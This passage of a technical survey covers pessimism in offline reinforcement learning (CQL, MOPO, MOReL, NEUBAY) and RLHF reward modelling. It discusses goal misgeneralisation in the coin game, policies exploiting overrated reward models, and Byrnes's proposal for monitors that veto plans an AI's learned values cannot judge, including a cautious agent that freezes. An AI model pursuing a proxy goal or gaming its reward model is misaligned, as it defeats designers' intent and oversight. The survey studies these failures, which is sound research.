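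### Conservative Q-learning

Counting breaks down when the states are camera images, since no two are ever quite the same. Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning or CQL, replaces the count with an extra term in the critic's training loss:

$$\alpha \Big( \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)] \Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}\Big[ \big(Q(s,a) - T(s,a)\big)^2 \Big]$$

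The first part lowers the estimates of actions that the current policy favours and raises those of actions common in the data, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The second part pulls estimates towards their targets, as usual.

If the critic is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, the result is easy to derive. Differentiating the loss with respect to one entry $Q(s,a)$ and setting the result to zero gives

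$$\alpha\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big) + \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big(Q(s,a) - T(s,a)\big) = 0,$$

and dividing by $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ gives

$$Q(s,a) = T(s,a) - \alpha \left( \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1 \right).$$

The new estimate is the usual one minus a penalty. The penalty is positive for actions the policy takes more often than they appear in the data, and negative for actions it takes less often.

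Take a one-step problem with two actions, where the policy $\pi$ chooses each half the time and $\alpha = 0.1$:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Average under $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Share of the data | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| $\pi/\pi_\beta - 1$ | −0.44 | 4 | 1.78 |
| Conservative estimate | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The penalty makes action 2, which had looked better, look worse. The policy's expected value falls from 0.6 to 0.42. The penalty can never raise this value, because the average penalty equals $\alpha \sum_a (\pi - \pi_\beta)^2 / \pi_\beta$, and a sum of squares divided by positive shares can't be negative.

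The estimate for action 1, however, has risen from 0.5 to 0.54. If its true reward is 0.5, the supposedly conservative critic now overestimates it. CQL gives a lower bound on the policy's value in a given state, but not on the value of each action.

Kumar and colleagues deliberately accepted this. Without the term that raises the estimates for common actions, every estimate is a lower bound, but a looser one. In the example, the estimates for the two actions would drop to 0.44 and 0.20, and the policy's estimated value to 0.32. On the three hopper datasets, the full method underestimated the policy's return by 43, 11 and 7 points, while the version without the term underestimated it by 151, 23 and 157.

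The flip in the table also depends on the policy the critic is evaluating. As the actor moves away from action 2, the penalty on that action shrinks. Kumar and colleagues show that the policy with the highest conservative value maximises its return in the recorded data minus $\alpha$ times its squared distance from $\pi_\beta$, as measured by the sum above. In the example, this policy takes action 2 in 19% of cases, compared with 10% in the data. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it takes action 2 every time.

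The guarantee covers only states in the dataset, and the proof assumes that every action appears in the data for each of those states. $\alpha$ must also be large enough to outweigh sampling error, although the necessary value falls as the dataset grows. The proofs cover tabular critics, linear critics and some kinds of neural network, but not deep networks in general. In practice, CQL did very well, particularly on mixtures of good and bad data. On a simulated two-legged walker, with recordings from an expert and a random policy, it reached a normalised score of 91, and none of the other methods that Kumar and colleagues tested scored above 3.

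### Distance from the data is not uncertainty

In the example, action 2 makes up 10% of the data, which could be ten records or ten million. With ten million, the penalty from a lower-confidence bound would almost vanish, but the CQL penalty stays the same unless somebody lowers $\alpha$.

Buckman and colleagues built their analysis around this difference. An *uncertainty-aware* method subtracts an estimate of how wrong each value could be, while a *proximal* method subtracts a penalty for departing from the data-collecting policy, however much is known about the alternative. They count CQL as proximal.

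The paper shows that a proximal penalty is a special case of an uncertainty-aware one, in which every action is assigned the largest possible error, $1/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and 1. This bound is valid but uninformative. The proximal methods the paper analyses may therefore not find the best policy even with infinite data, because the penalty remains when there is no uncertainty left. If the penalty is high enough, these methods just imitate the behaviour in the data.

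Their experiments on a small grid agreed with this. As the dataset grew from one record to 200,000, the uncertainty-aware method approached the best possible performance, while the proximal method levelled off somewhat above plain imitation. In tests with neural networks on four simplified Atari games, the proximal method matched good recordings and improved on poor ones, except in Freeway, where it barely beat imitation even though an agent with no pessimism did almost perfectly on some of the datasets.

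Buckman and colleagues concluded that research should move away from proximal methods, but that nobody yet knew how to compute a useful uncertainty estimate for a neural network. Kumar and colleagues had earlier argued that offline learning needs very accurate uncertainty estimates, and that methods depending on them had generally performed poorly. The hopper results support this, since even the lowest estimate from twenty critics was far too high. Critics trained on the same records probably share many errors, as reward networks in an ensemble do.

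Both kinds of method also take the reward labels as given. A lower-confidence bound allows for noise in the recorded rewards, and with enough records it converges to their averages. If the labels give reward for reaching the wall when the designer wanted the agent to reach the coin, the bound converges to the average of the wrong reward.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

All of this describes the critic, but the actor is what gets deployed. The theory partly assumes that the actor follows the critic. When both networks change during training, Kumar and colleagues' lower bound holds only if the actor stays close to the policy that picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the critic's estimate. For this reason, they set the actor's learning rate to a tenth of the critic's.

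Some experiments suggest that pessimism shapes what actors do, though not through the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward labels in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. On the hopper, where the task is to move forward fast without falling, a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC still learned good policies. These often outperformed both the data-collecting policy and a policy trained to imitate it, and in some cases they beat policies trained on the correct reward.

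A small grid world shows how this can happen. The true reward is +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. The recordings stop as soon as the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. The learning algorithm assumes the worst about anything beyond the end of a recording, so it gives a low value to runs that end early, whatever their reward labels. The safest-looking plan is therefore to go to the key, where the recordings continue. All three sets of wrong labels produced the same successful policy. An imitator failed because it copied the actions that were common at each location without regard to where they led.

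Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the constrained problem of maximising the labelled return while staying within the data over the long run. If the labels are useless, only the constraint is left. The resulting behaviour is good when nearly every policy that stays within the data is good, a condition they call positive data bias. Data collectors often create this bias unintentionally, for example by ending a robot's run when it falls.

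The failures fit the explanation too. In the datasets for a simulated running cheetah, every run lasts 1,000 steps, so run length carries no information. Policies trained on this data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Training with wrong rewards also worked less well on hopper and walker data that mixed many policies, because there were many ways to stay within the data and only some were good. CQL was less robust than ATAC and failed with wrong rewards on nearly all of the walker datasets, apart from the expert's.

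This can be useful for safety. Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a safety cost from a benchmark and ran ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. On most tasks, these performed about as well as the best specialised algorithm for safe learning, which had all the data and the cost limit. Keeping a policy to familiar behaviour might limit the damage it does whatever its goal, but only if the familiar behaviour is acceptable.

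The instinct can also work against the designer. Li and colleagues warn that if the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. The coin game looks like an example. In recordings of the original levels, every successful run ends at the right-hand wall, so a policy that stays close to the recordings will head for the wall. It would probably do so whether the labels rewarded the coin, the wall or nothing at all. Pessimism of this kind would strengthen the policy's tendency to head for the wall.

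### From the critic to the actor

The critic's estimates also have to carry over to the actor, which learns from them in a second stage of training. Researchers had mostly blamed poor results in offline learning on bad value estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this with 15,488 training runs across eight environments. They trained each critic and froze it, then used different methods to extract an actor from it.

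The extraction method often mattered more than how the critic had learned. One popular method, advantage-weighted regression, copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those the critic rates highly. Another, DDPG+BC, shifts the actor's choices toward actions the critic rates more highly, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. On exploratory data from a simulated walker, one type of critic led to a score of 99 with advantage-weighted regression and 191 with DDPG+BC. DDPG+BC roughly matched or beat advantage-weighted regression in 15 of 16 comparisons.

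Part of the reason is that weighted copying can't produce actions outside the range of the recorded actions, and a few highly weighted records can dominate the training. Whether pessimism reaches the policy therefore depends on more than the critic, because two actors trained from the same critic's frozen estimates can behave quite differently, even on the task they trained for.

Park and colleagues also found that the actors' remaining mistakes occurred mostly in unfamiliar states. They measured how far each actor's choices were from those of a near-optimal policy on the training records, on held-out records, and on the states the actor reached when it ran. They then let the agents practise in the real environment. In many tasks the agents improved and their errors fell on the states they reached themselves, but their errors on the recorded states hardly changed. The actors had apparently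 already learned about as much as they could about the recorded states, which are the ones the CQL guarantee covers.

Park and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data from as many relevant states as possible, even if that means recording worse actions. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that diverse data can hurt. The difference is probably in the reward labels. Park and colleagues trained on correct rewards, and wide coverage helps an agent pursue the right goal. When the rewards are wrong, narrow coverage leaves the agent fewer ways to go wrong. Someone unsure whether the labels capture the intended goal would have to weigh these two effects.

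Another remedy is to keep the critic after training. Park and colleagues adjust each action just before the agent takes it, moving it a little in the direction that most increases the frozen critic's estimate:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

This takes one extra line of code and improved performance on many of their tasks.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, go further and train the actor only to imitate the data, never on the critic's estimates. When the system runs, the actor generates several actions and the system takes the one with the highest estimate from the critic. With a critic trained by implicit Q-learning, a standard offline method, this method raised average success on 30 navigation and manipulation tasks from 47.89% to 68.49%.

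A plain Q-learning critic with no built-in pessimism averaged about 61%. It can work without pessimistic estimates because it only compares actions that resemble the recorded ones, so the caution comes from limiting the candidates instead. The number of candidates then controls how cautious the policy is. On a task with two cubes, the success rate was 5% with one candidate, 77% with four and 62% with thirty-two. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to odd proposals that the critic overrates, which become more likely as the number of candidates grows.

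They also varied the strength of the penalty in ordinary CQL on the same task. They measured how far the actor strayed from the data by the share of its actions that fell outside a region holding 95% of an imitator's actions. This share was lowest at $\alpha = 2$, but success peaked at $\alpha = 10$, and still higher values reduced success without bringing the actor closer to the data. They suggest that a very strong penalty flattens the critic's estimates until they barely differ between good and bad actions. So a more pessimistic critic doesn't reliably produce an actor that stays closer to the data. Finding the best $\alpha$ or number of candidates also means trying policies out in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Buckman and colleagues had already raised this problem about tuning $\alpha$.

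A system that uses its critic to choose among candidate actions at every step is acting on an explicit estimate, so it is no longer an end-to-end policy. A bound on the estimate's error therefore limits how much the system loses in choosing among those candidates. But the critic must be accurate in the states the system actually visits, and it still estimates value under the labelled reward.

### Two goals in the coin game

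The clearest evidence that an actor's behavior can diverge from its critic's value estimates comes from the coin game, where Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train an actor and a critic together. The training was online and involved no pessimism, so the result shows that this divergence is possible, but not how often it happens in offline learning.

They first examined the critic alone, using 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned to value the end of the level instead of the coin.

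Langosco and colleagues then changed the game so that the agent could walk through the final wall. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An actor that shared the critic's goal would have stopped there or turned back after passing through, but the agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Because the actor pursued rightward movement while the critic assigned high value to the wall, they call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true value function.

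A designer who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall, which is wrong, though closer to the truth than "the agent wants the coin". Lowering the critic's estimates beyond the wall after training would not have changed the agent's behavior, because the actor doesn't use them to choose actions.

Their other experiments produced different proxies. In one maze, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In a third game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests and trained where keys were scarce. When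 given twice as many keys as chests, they made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

Changing the training data helped most in the coin game. When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. In those levels, running to the wall and getting the coin earn different rewards, so training can distinguish between them. A penalty on the critic's estimates doesn't add this information.

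Suppose someone runs conservative Q-learning on recordings of the original levels, with correct labels. A policy that seeks the coin and one that seeks the wall choose the same actions in every recorded state. The conservative estimate for those states depends on the policy only through those actions, so both policies receive the same value and the same lower bound. Under the theorem's conditions, each will collect at least that much labelled reward on levels like the recorded ones. More recordings of the same levels or a different $\alpha$ would change the bound equally for both policies. On levels where the coin has moved, the coin-seeking policy takes it and the wall-seeking one may run past it, and the bound doesn't apply to either policy.

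## What changes when an agent plans with learned reward and value predictions?

A critic like the one in conservative Q-learning scores one action at a time. An agent with a learned world-model can predict where a whole sequence of actions will lead. It needs a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, usually in a compressed internal code instead of pixels. A reward head predicts the immediate reward at each imagined step, and a value head predicts the return from some imagined state onwards. The agent can then score a plan of $H$ actions:

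$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} \hat r_{H-1} + \gamma^H\, \hat V(\hat s_H)$$

How much each head matters depends on the length of the plan. If rewards arrive at a steady rate and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value head supplies about 90% of a ten-step plan's score. An agent that was pessimistic only about its reward head would then apply no pessimism to most of that score.

Some agents use these predictions when they act. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, runs a tree search before every move. It simulates many sequences of actions, scores them using its reward and value predictions, and picks a move based on the results. PlaNet, an earlier agent, plans with a transition model and a reward model. It generates action sequences, then repeatedly generates new ones closer to those with the highest predicted reward.

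Dreamer, which grew out of PlaNet, trains an actor and a critic on trajectories imagined with its world-model. After training, the actor chooses the actions. It still receives the state tracked by the transition model, but neither the reward head nor the value head scores its options. Dreamer is therefore an end-to-end policy for the purposes of pessimism.

On a level where the coin has moved, a MuZero-style agent can compute a worst case for the plans it is considering. With a Dreamer-style agent, the designer can only build caution into the imagined training, and the actor may not stay cautious on levels that training didn't cover.

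### A penalty for unreliable predictions

The best-known way to make a learned model pessimistic comes from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*. They begin with an exact formula for how far a model misjudges a policy. Let $T$ be the true transitions, $\hat T$ the learned ones, and $\eta(\pi)$ and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ the policy's expected return under each. Then

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T}\, V^\pi(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\, V^\pi(s') \Big],$$

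where the outer average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. The model overrates a policy to the extent that the states it predicts are worth more than the states that would really follow.

No state is worth more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The error at each step is therefore at most that value times the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. If $u(s,a)$ is an upper bound on this distance, the agent can train on a penalised reward:

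$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The penalised return in the model never exceeds the policy's true return, so the loss is at most $2\lambda$ times the total discounted $u$ along the best policy's path in the model.

This $\lambda$ is far too large in practice. With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error bound of 0.01 would cancel almost all of the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ instead.

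MOReL, which another group developed at the same time, draws a hard line instead. It sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown, according to how much the models in an ensemble disagree. Every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state $\perp$, which the agent can never leave:

$$\hat P_{\text{pess}}(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \hat P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is known} \\ 1 \text{ for } s' = \perp & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown} \end{cases}$$

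The absorbing state $\perp$ usually carries a large negative reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that cutting imagined runs short at doubtful steps is equivalent to using a MOReL-style model where $\perp$ has zero reward. This makes $\perp$ unattractive when other rewards are positive, but attractive when every other step has a negative reward. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

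Both rules can allow behaviour absent from the recordings if the model predicts its effects well. In one test, Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah running and relabelled them with a reward for jumping as well as running. The best recorded run earned 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO earned 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the same algorithm without the penalty and 1,070 for the best model-free method. MOPO did worse on recordings from a single half-trained policy. With such data for a two-legged walker, it scored 18, compared with 81 for the best model-free method.

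### What the penalty measures

The proof assumes the reward function is known, so $u$ covers only errors in predicted transitions. Li and colleagues, in their work on the survival instinct, point out that MOReL makes the same assumption. Yu and colleagues explain in a footnote that a learned reward can be included by treating it as another coordinate of the next state. Their $u$ would then also have to bound the reward head's error, which nobody can check without knowing the true reward.

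In MOPO's code, $u$ is a rough substitute for the bound. Each model in an ensemble predicts an average and a spread for the next state and reward, and $u$ is the largest spread that any of them predicts. This spread is a model's estimate of noise. If five models all correctly predicted a fair die, the agent would be penalized for the wide spread even though the models agreed perfectly and had nothing left to learn. There would be hardly any penalty if five confident models contradicted one another. Later researchers tried measures based on disagreement within the ensemble in MOPO, according to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024).

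*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) used disagreement to train a walking policy for a four-legged robot. Here $u$ is the variance among five predictions of the robot's next observation. During imagined runs, $u$ rose and fell with the model's actual errors, so it could serve as a penalty. When $\lambda$ was 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in imagination, but under the real dynamics the robot often collided with things or failed to walk. When $\lambda$ was 2 or more, the policy became too cautious. A value in between worked well, but the robot can't adjust $\lambda$ after training because the policy runs without computing $u$.

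A bachelor's thesis, *Acting in the Face of Uncertainty* by van Wolfswinkel (2024), applied the penalty while the agent was choosing its moves. The agent played a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, running 128 simulations before each move and looking up to 32 steps ahead. It had a reward head but no value head. Each of five networks carried its own imagined state forward, and the search subtracted the standard deviation of their predicted rewards. The average score rose from 6.28 to 10.59. The ensemble did not improve the score without the penalty, and too large a penalty reduced the score to zero. This is only modest evidence because it comes from one small game and three training runs, but it shows that a planner can use this kind of penalty while it acts.

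| Method | What $u$ measures | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Largest spread any one model predicts for the next state and reward | While training a policy |
| MOReL | Whether disagreement among models passes a threshold | While training a policy |
| Li, Krause and Hutter | Variance among predictions of the next observation | While training a policy |
| van Wolfswinkel | Standard deviation of predicted rewards | While choosing an action |

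Only the last of these is mainly about reward, and even there the disagreement can come from the dynamics, since each of the five networks may be predicting rewards for a different imagined future.

### Five heads with the same mistake

Suppose a planner for the coin game has a perfect transition model and five reward heads, all trained on levels where the coin lay against the wall. On a new level, the coin is elsewhere. All five heads may have learned to predict reward for reaching the wall. For example, they might predict 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 for arriving there without the coin, and zero for everything else. Their average is 1.00 and their standard deviation is about 0.014. Because the heads agree, the penalty is tiny even though all five are wrong.

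No value of $\lambda$ makes the agent go for the coin. The detour through the coin also ends at the wall, so the agent incurs the same penalty there, discounted for the later arrival. The straight run scores $1 - 0.014\lambda$, and the detour scores 0.9 times as much. The straight run scores higher until $\lambda$ reaches about 70. Beyond that, both scores are negative and the agent does best by standing still.

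Now suppose that one of the five heads has learned "coin" instead. The agent's choice then depends on whether it measures disagreement at each step, as MOPO and van Wolfswinkel's planner do, or over the whole plan:

| Heads | Where the penalty applies | Straight to the wall | Detour through the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five "wall" | Each step | $1 - 0.014\lambda$ | $0.9 - 0.013\lambda$ |
| Four "wall", one "coin" | Each step | $0.8 - 0.4\lambda$ | $0.9 - 0.72\lambda$ |
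| Four "wall", one "coin" | Return of the whole plan | $0.8 - 0.4\lambda$ | $0.9$ |

A penalty at each step lowers the detour's score more, because the heads' predictions differ on the reward for the coin and again on the reward for the wall. For $\lambda$ between about 0.31 and 2, this supposedly pessimistic agent runs straight past the coin, although it would take the detour with no penalty. Above 2, both scores are negative and it stands still. But every head predicts a total return of 0.9 for the detour, so measuring disagreement over whole plans removes the penalty, and the agent takes the coin as it would under the max-min rule. A planner with several reward heads should therefore sum each head's predicted rewards over the whole plan before comparing the heads.

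How often heads share a mistake probably depends on what is new about the situation. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of reward models on records of a two-armed slot machine in which nobody had ever pulled the second arm. The models' predictions for that arm differed sharply, with about ten times the uncertainty of those for the first, because no record constrained them and random differences between the networks showed. Disagreement may be less useful for detecting a mistake about a wall without a coin. The heads were trained on many walls with reward, so they may all predict reward there too.

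Common design choices may make this worse. The five prediction heads in Li, Krause and Hutter's model share one network that extracts features from the history of observations. If a planner's reward heads shared such a network and its features left out the coin, no head could learn to value it, however much their starting weights differed. Van Wolfswinkel trained separate networks but gave each the full dataset, because separate portions led to lower scores. Using the same data for every network removes one source of disagreement between them.

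### Better predictions, worse outcomes

Planning narrows the gap between the agent's reward and value estimates and its effective goal, because the search uses those estimates to choose actions, but it doesn't make them match the designer's intention. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses this kind of agent to distinguish two failures. An agent with a poor transition model acts incompetently in new situations, and a better model would probably help. But if its reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model could make goal misgeneralisation worse, since the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

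This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the coin game makes it plausible. An agent that plays clumsily sometimes hits the coin by accident, while one that predicts every jump correctly can take the quickest route to the wall and miss any coin off that route.

The argument also applies to pessimism about dynamics. A penalty on uncertain transitions favours plans whose effects the agent can predict. If the reward head predicts high reward at the wall, the favoured plans are those that reliably reach the wall. MOPO's penalty can therefore work as intended and make an agent with the wrong goal pursue it more reliably. Hedging against a misread goal requires plausible alternative rewards, which uncertainty about the next state doesn't provide.

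### Is the pessimism necessary?

Ni and colleagues' main result challenges the need for a penalty even when the reward labels are correct. Their method, NEUBAY (first released in December 2025), treats an ensemble of 100 world models as a sample of possible environments and trains a policy to maximise the average return across them. Each imagined run uses a single model, and the policy remembers the whole episode, including the rewards, so it can learn to identify which kind of world it is in and adapt.

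On the slot machine, the known arm pays out half the time. An agent that penalizes uncertainty heavily enough chooses that arm for all 100 pulls. The Bayesian agent tries the unknown arm for a while and then keeps to whichever seems better. It does slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when the unknown arm is bad, and much better when that arm is good.

In larger problems, removing the penalty brings back the overestimates that pessimism was meant to control. NEUBAY counters them with long imagined runs, often between 64 and 512 steps. In the formula for scoring a plan, the value estimate has weight $\gamma^H$, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ falls from 90% after ten steps to 8% after 256. In long runs, the policy therefore learns mostly from predicted rewards, which Ni and colleagues found less biased than the critic's estimates.

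The method still uses uncertainty to decide when to stop an imagined run, ending it once the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. The critic's estimate then replaces the rest of the run, so stopping is not penalized as it is in MOReL. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cut-off to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, scores fell almost to zero on 16 datasets and the critic's estimates became far too high.

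NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, although only three of the improvements were statistically significant. Its averages were lower than those of the best pessimistic model-based methods:

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running, D4RL data | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Simulated walking and running, NeoRL data | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects with a robot arm | 21.1 | 28.1 |
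| Steering a four-legged robot through mazes | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, 5 of the 7 with middling behaviour and moderate variety, and only 3 of the 15 with narrow recordings. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY made little difference to its average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks, and a large one lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. But on one hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. As is common in this research, Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the true environment.

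These results are good evidence that pessimism is not required for a high average score, particularly when the recorded behaviour was poor and the agent can recover from experiments. They are weaker evidence about safety. Trying an unknown arm on a slot machine uses up only a few pulls, but some real-world experiments are irreversible, and Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that all the models share. If all 100 models predict reward for the wall, their average does too. A policy that could see the true reward might notice after reaching the wall that it had received none, but its training would have given it no practice in looking for a coin.

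### Caution about unfamiliar plans

Steve Byrnes has considered how a more capable planner might notice that its learned values are no longer reliable. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that works somewhat like a human brain, forming thoughts and plans and keeping those that its learned value function rates highly. In the research path he calls "Controlled AGI", the designers choose the values they want the system to have and then try to instil them.

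The value function in this proposal consists of many learned functions, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. Each scores a plan on one quality, such as helpfulness or avoiding deception. The designers might train them on videos labeled to show where each quality appears. To combine the scores, Byrnes suggests strongly diminishing returns or minimum scores that a plan must reach, because in a simple sum an enormous score on one quality could outweigh disastrous scores on the others.

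A separate monitor would watch for plans near the limit of what the assessors can judge. Signs might include a wide spread in one assessor's prediction, assessors diverging in new ways, or a world-model entering a state to which it assigns a very low probability. When the monitor fires, the simplest response is to force the plan's overall value below zero so the agent drops it.

Some of these signs could appear even if five copies of a reward head agreed. In the coin game's training levels, the outputs of an assessor for coins and an assessor for walls would always have risen together. On the new level, one would rise without the other, and the monitor could react to that. But this requires someone to have thought of giving the system an assessor for coins, just as BROIL's designers had to supply the features from which it built its reward hypotheses.

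Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about detecting such cases but has no good answer for what the agent should do next. One of his doubts is about the labels. A video of Alice deceiving Bob could teach a system to dislike deception wherever it occurs, when the designers wanted it to avoid deceiving people itself. The broader motive frightens him because a system that wants to stop all deception has a reason to interfere with everyone. The designers could instead label the system's own actions, but they would have to let it act first, and the labels can't easily distinguish lying from getting caught.

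Byrnes also expects a cautious agent to freeze if every plan looks doubtful. He doesn't think this is dangerous in itself, since a system that is sometimes paralysed could still do useful work, such as helping to design a safer successor. But if it never got anything done, its programmers would presumably keep reducing its caution until it did, and he doesn't know whether the remaining caution would keep it safe.

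## Can pessimism during training shape the goal of an end-to-end policy?

Planners and monitors like these apply pessimism while the agent acts. A designer can instead apply it only during training and then deploy the policy alone.

Most attempts to do this involve language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher. The language model is the policy, and it trains to maximise

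$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities differ from those of the reference policy, the model this training starts from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. After training, the language model can answer without the reward model.

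A reward model can fit the human comparisons well and still mislead the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a problem of optimising against an objective estimated from data, which pushes the policy towards responses unlike those that people compared. Some of the resulting answers are repetitive or wordy, and score well even though people dislike them. The critics in offline learning had the same weakness, because the actor learned to choose actions that they overrated.

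### Putting a price on doubt

The usual reward model returns one number per response, with no sign of how uncertain it is, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) blames this for some of the over-optimisation. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start instead from a probability distribution $p$ over the reward that a response deserves. An adversary may swap $p$ for a less favourable distribution $Q$, but it pays for the change:

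$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Suppose a response is equally likely to deserve a reward of +1 or −1. At $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the probability of −1 from 50% to 88%, which lowers the expected reward to −0.76. Adding the 0.33 penalty for changing the probabilities gives the policy a training reward of −0.43. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for the same change is smaller, so the adversary puts nearly all the probability on −1 and the training reward falls to −0.93.

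| $\beta$ | Average | Pessimistic reward | Average minus variance/$2\beta$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.93 | −5.00 | −1 |

The formula therefore goes from the average to the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks. The fourth column shows a common approximation, which is exact if the distribution is a bell curve. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives a reward five times as bad as the worst possible reward. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because a handful of reward models is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance has a typical error of about 71% when estimated from five models.

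They also derive a formula with the signs reversed, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, by treating high reward as evidence that a response is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty. This formula gives +0.43 for the same response at $\beta = 1$. Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself require caution, so the designer has to decide to be pessimistic.

Both formulas depend on the accuracy of $p$. Ordinary training turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label, which makes the estimated probabilities less reliable. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) instead bases uncertainty on the number of comparisons. Each recorded run gets a distribution whose two parameters act like counts of votes for and against it. In the paper's illustration, the shorter of two routes produces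 more varied runs, so people compare each run less often. A policy trained on CVaR therefore takes the longer route, which people have judged more thoroughly.

It also matters whether the minimum is taken separately for each response or once for all of them. Penalising each response for its uncertainty takes the worst case for each one separately, even if no single reward function could be that bad for all of them. Planners that penalise disagreement at each step have a similar problem. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), have the adversary choose one set of weights for the reward model's last layer and apply it to all responses. They prove that this is less conservative than penalising each response separately. But the adversary can't change the features that feed the last layer, so it can't choose a reward function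 that depends on anything those features leave out. Reward heads that share a network have the same limitation.

### A reward model that can do without the KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning or PET, looks for the reward function that solves

$$\min_r \Big[ V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big] + c\, \mathcal{L}(r).$$

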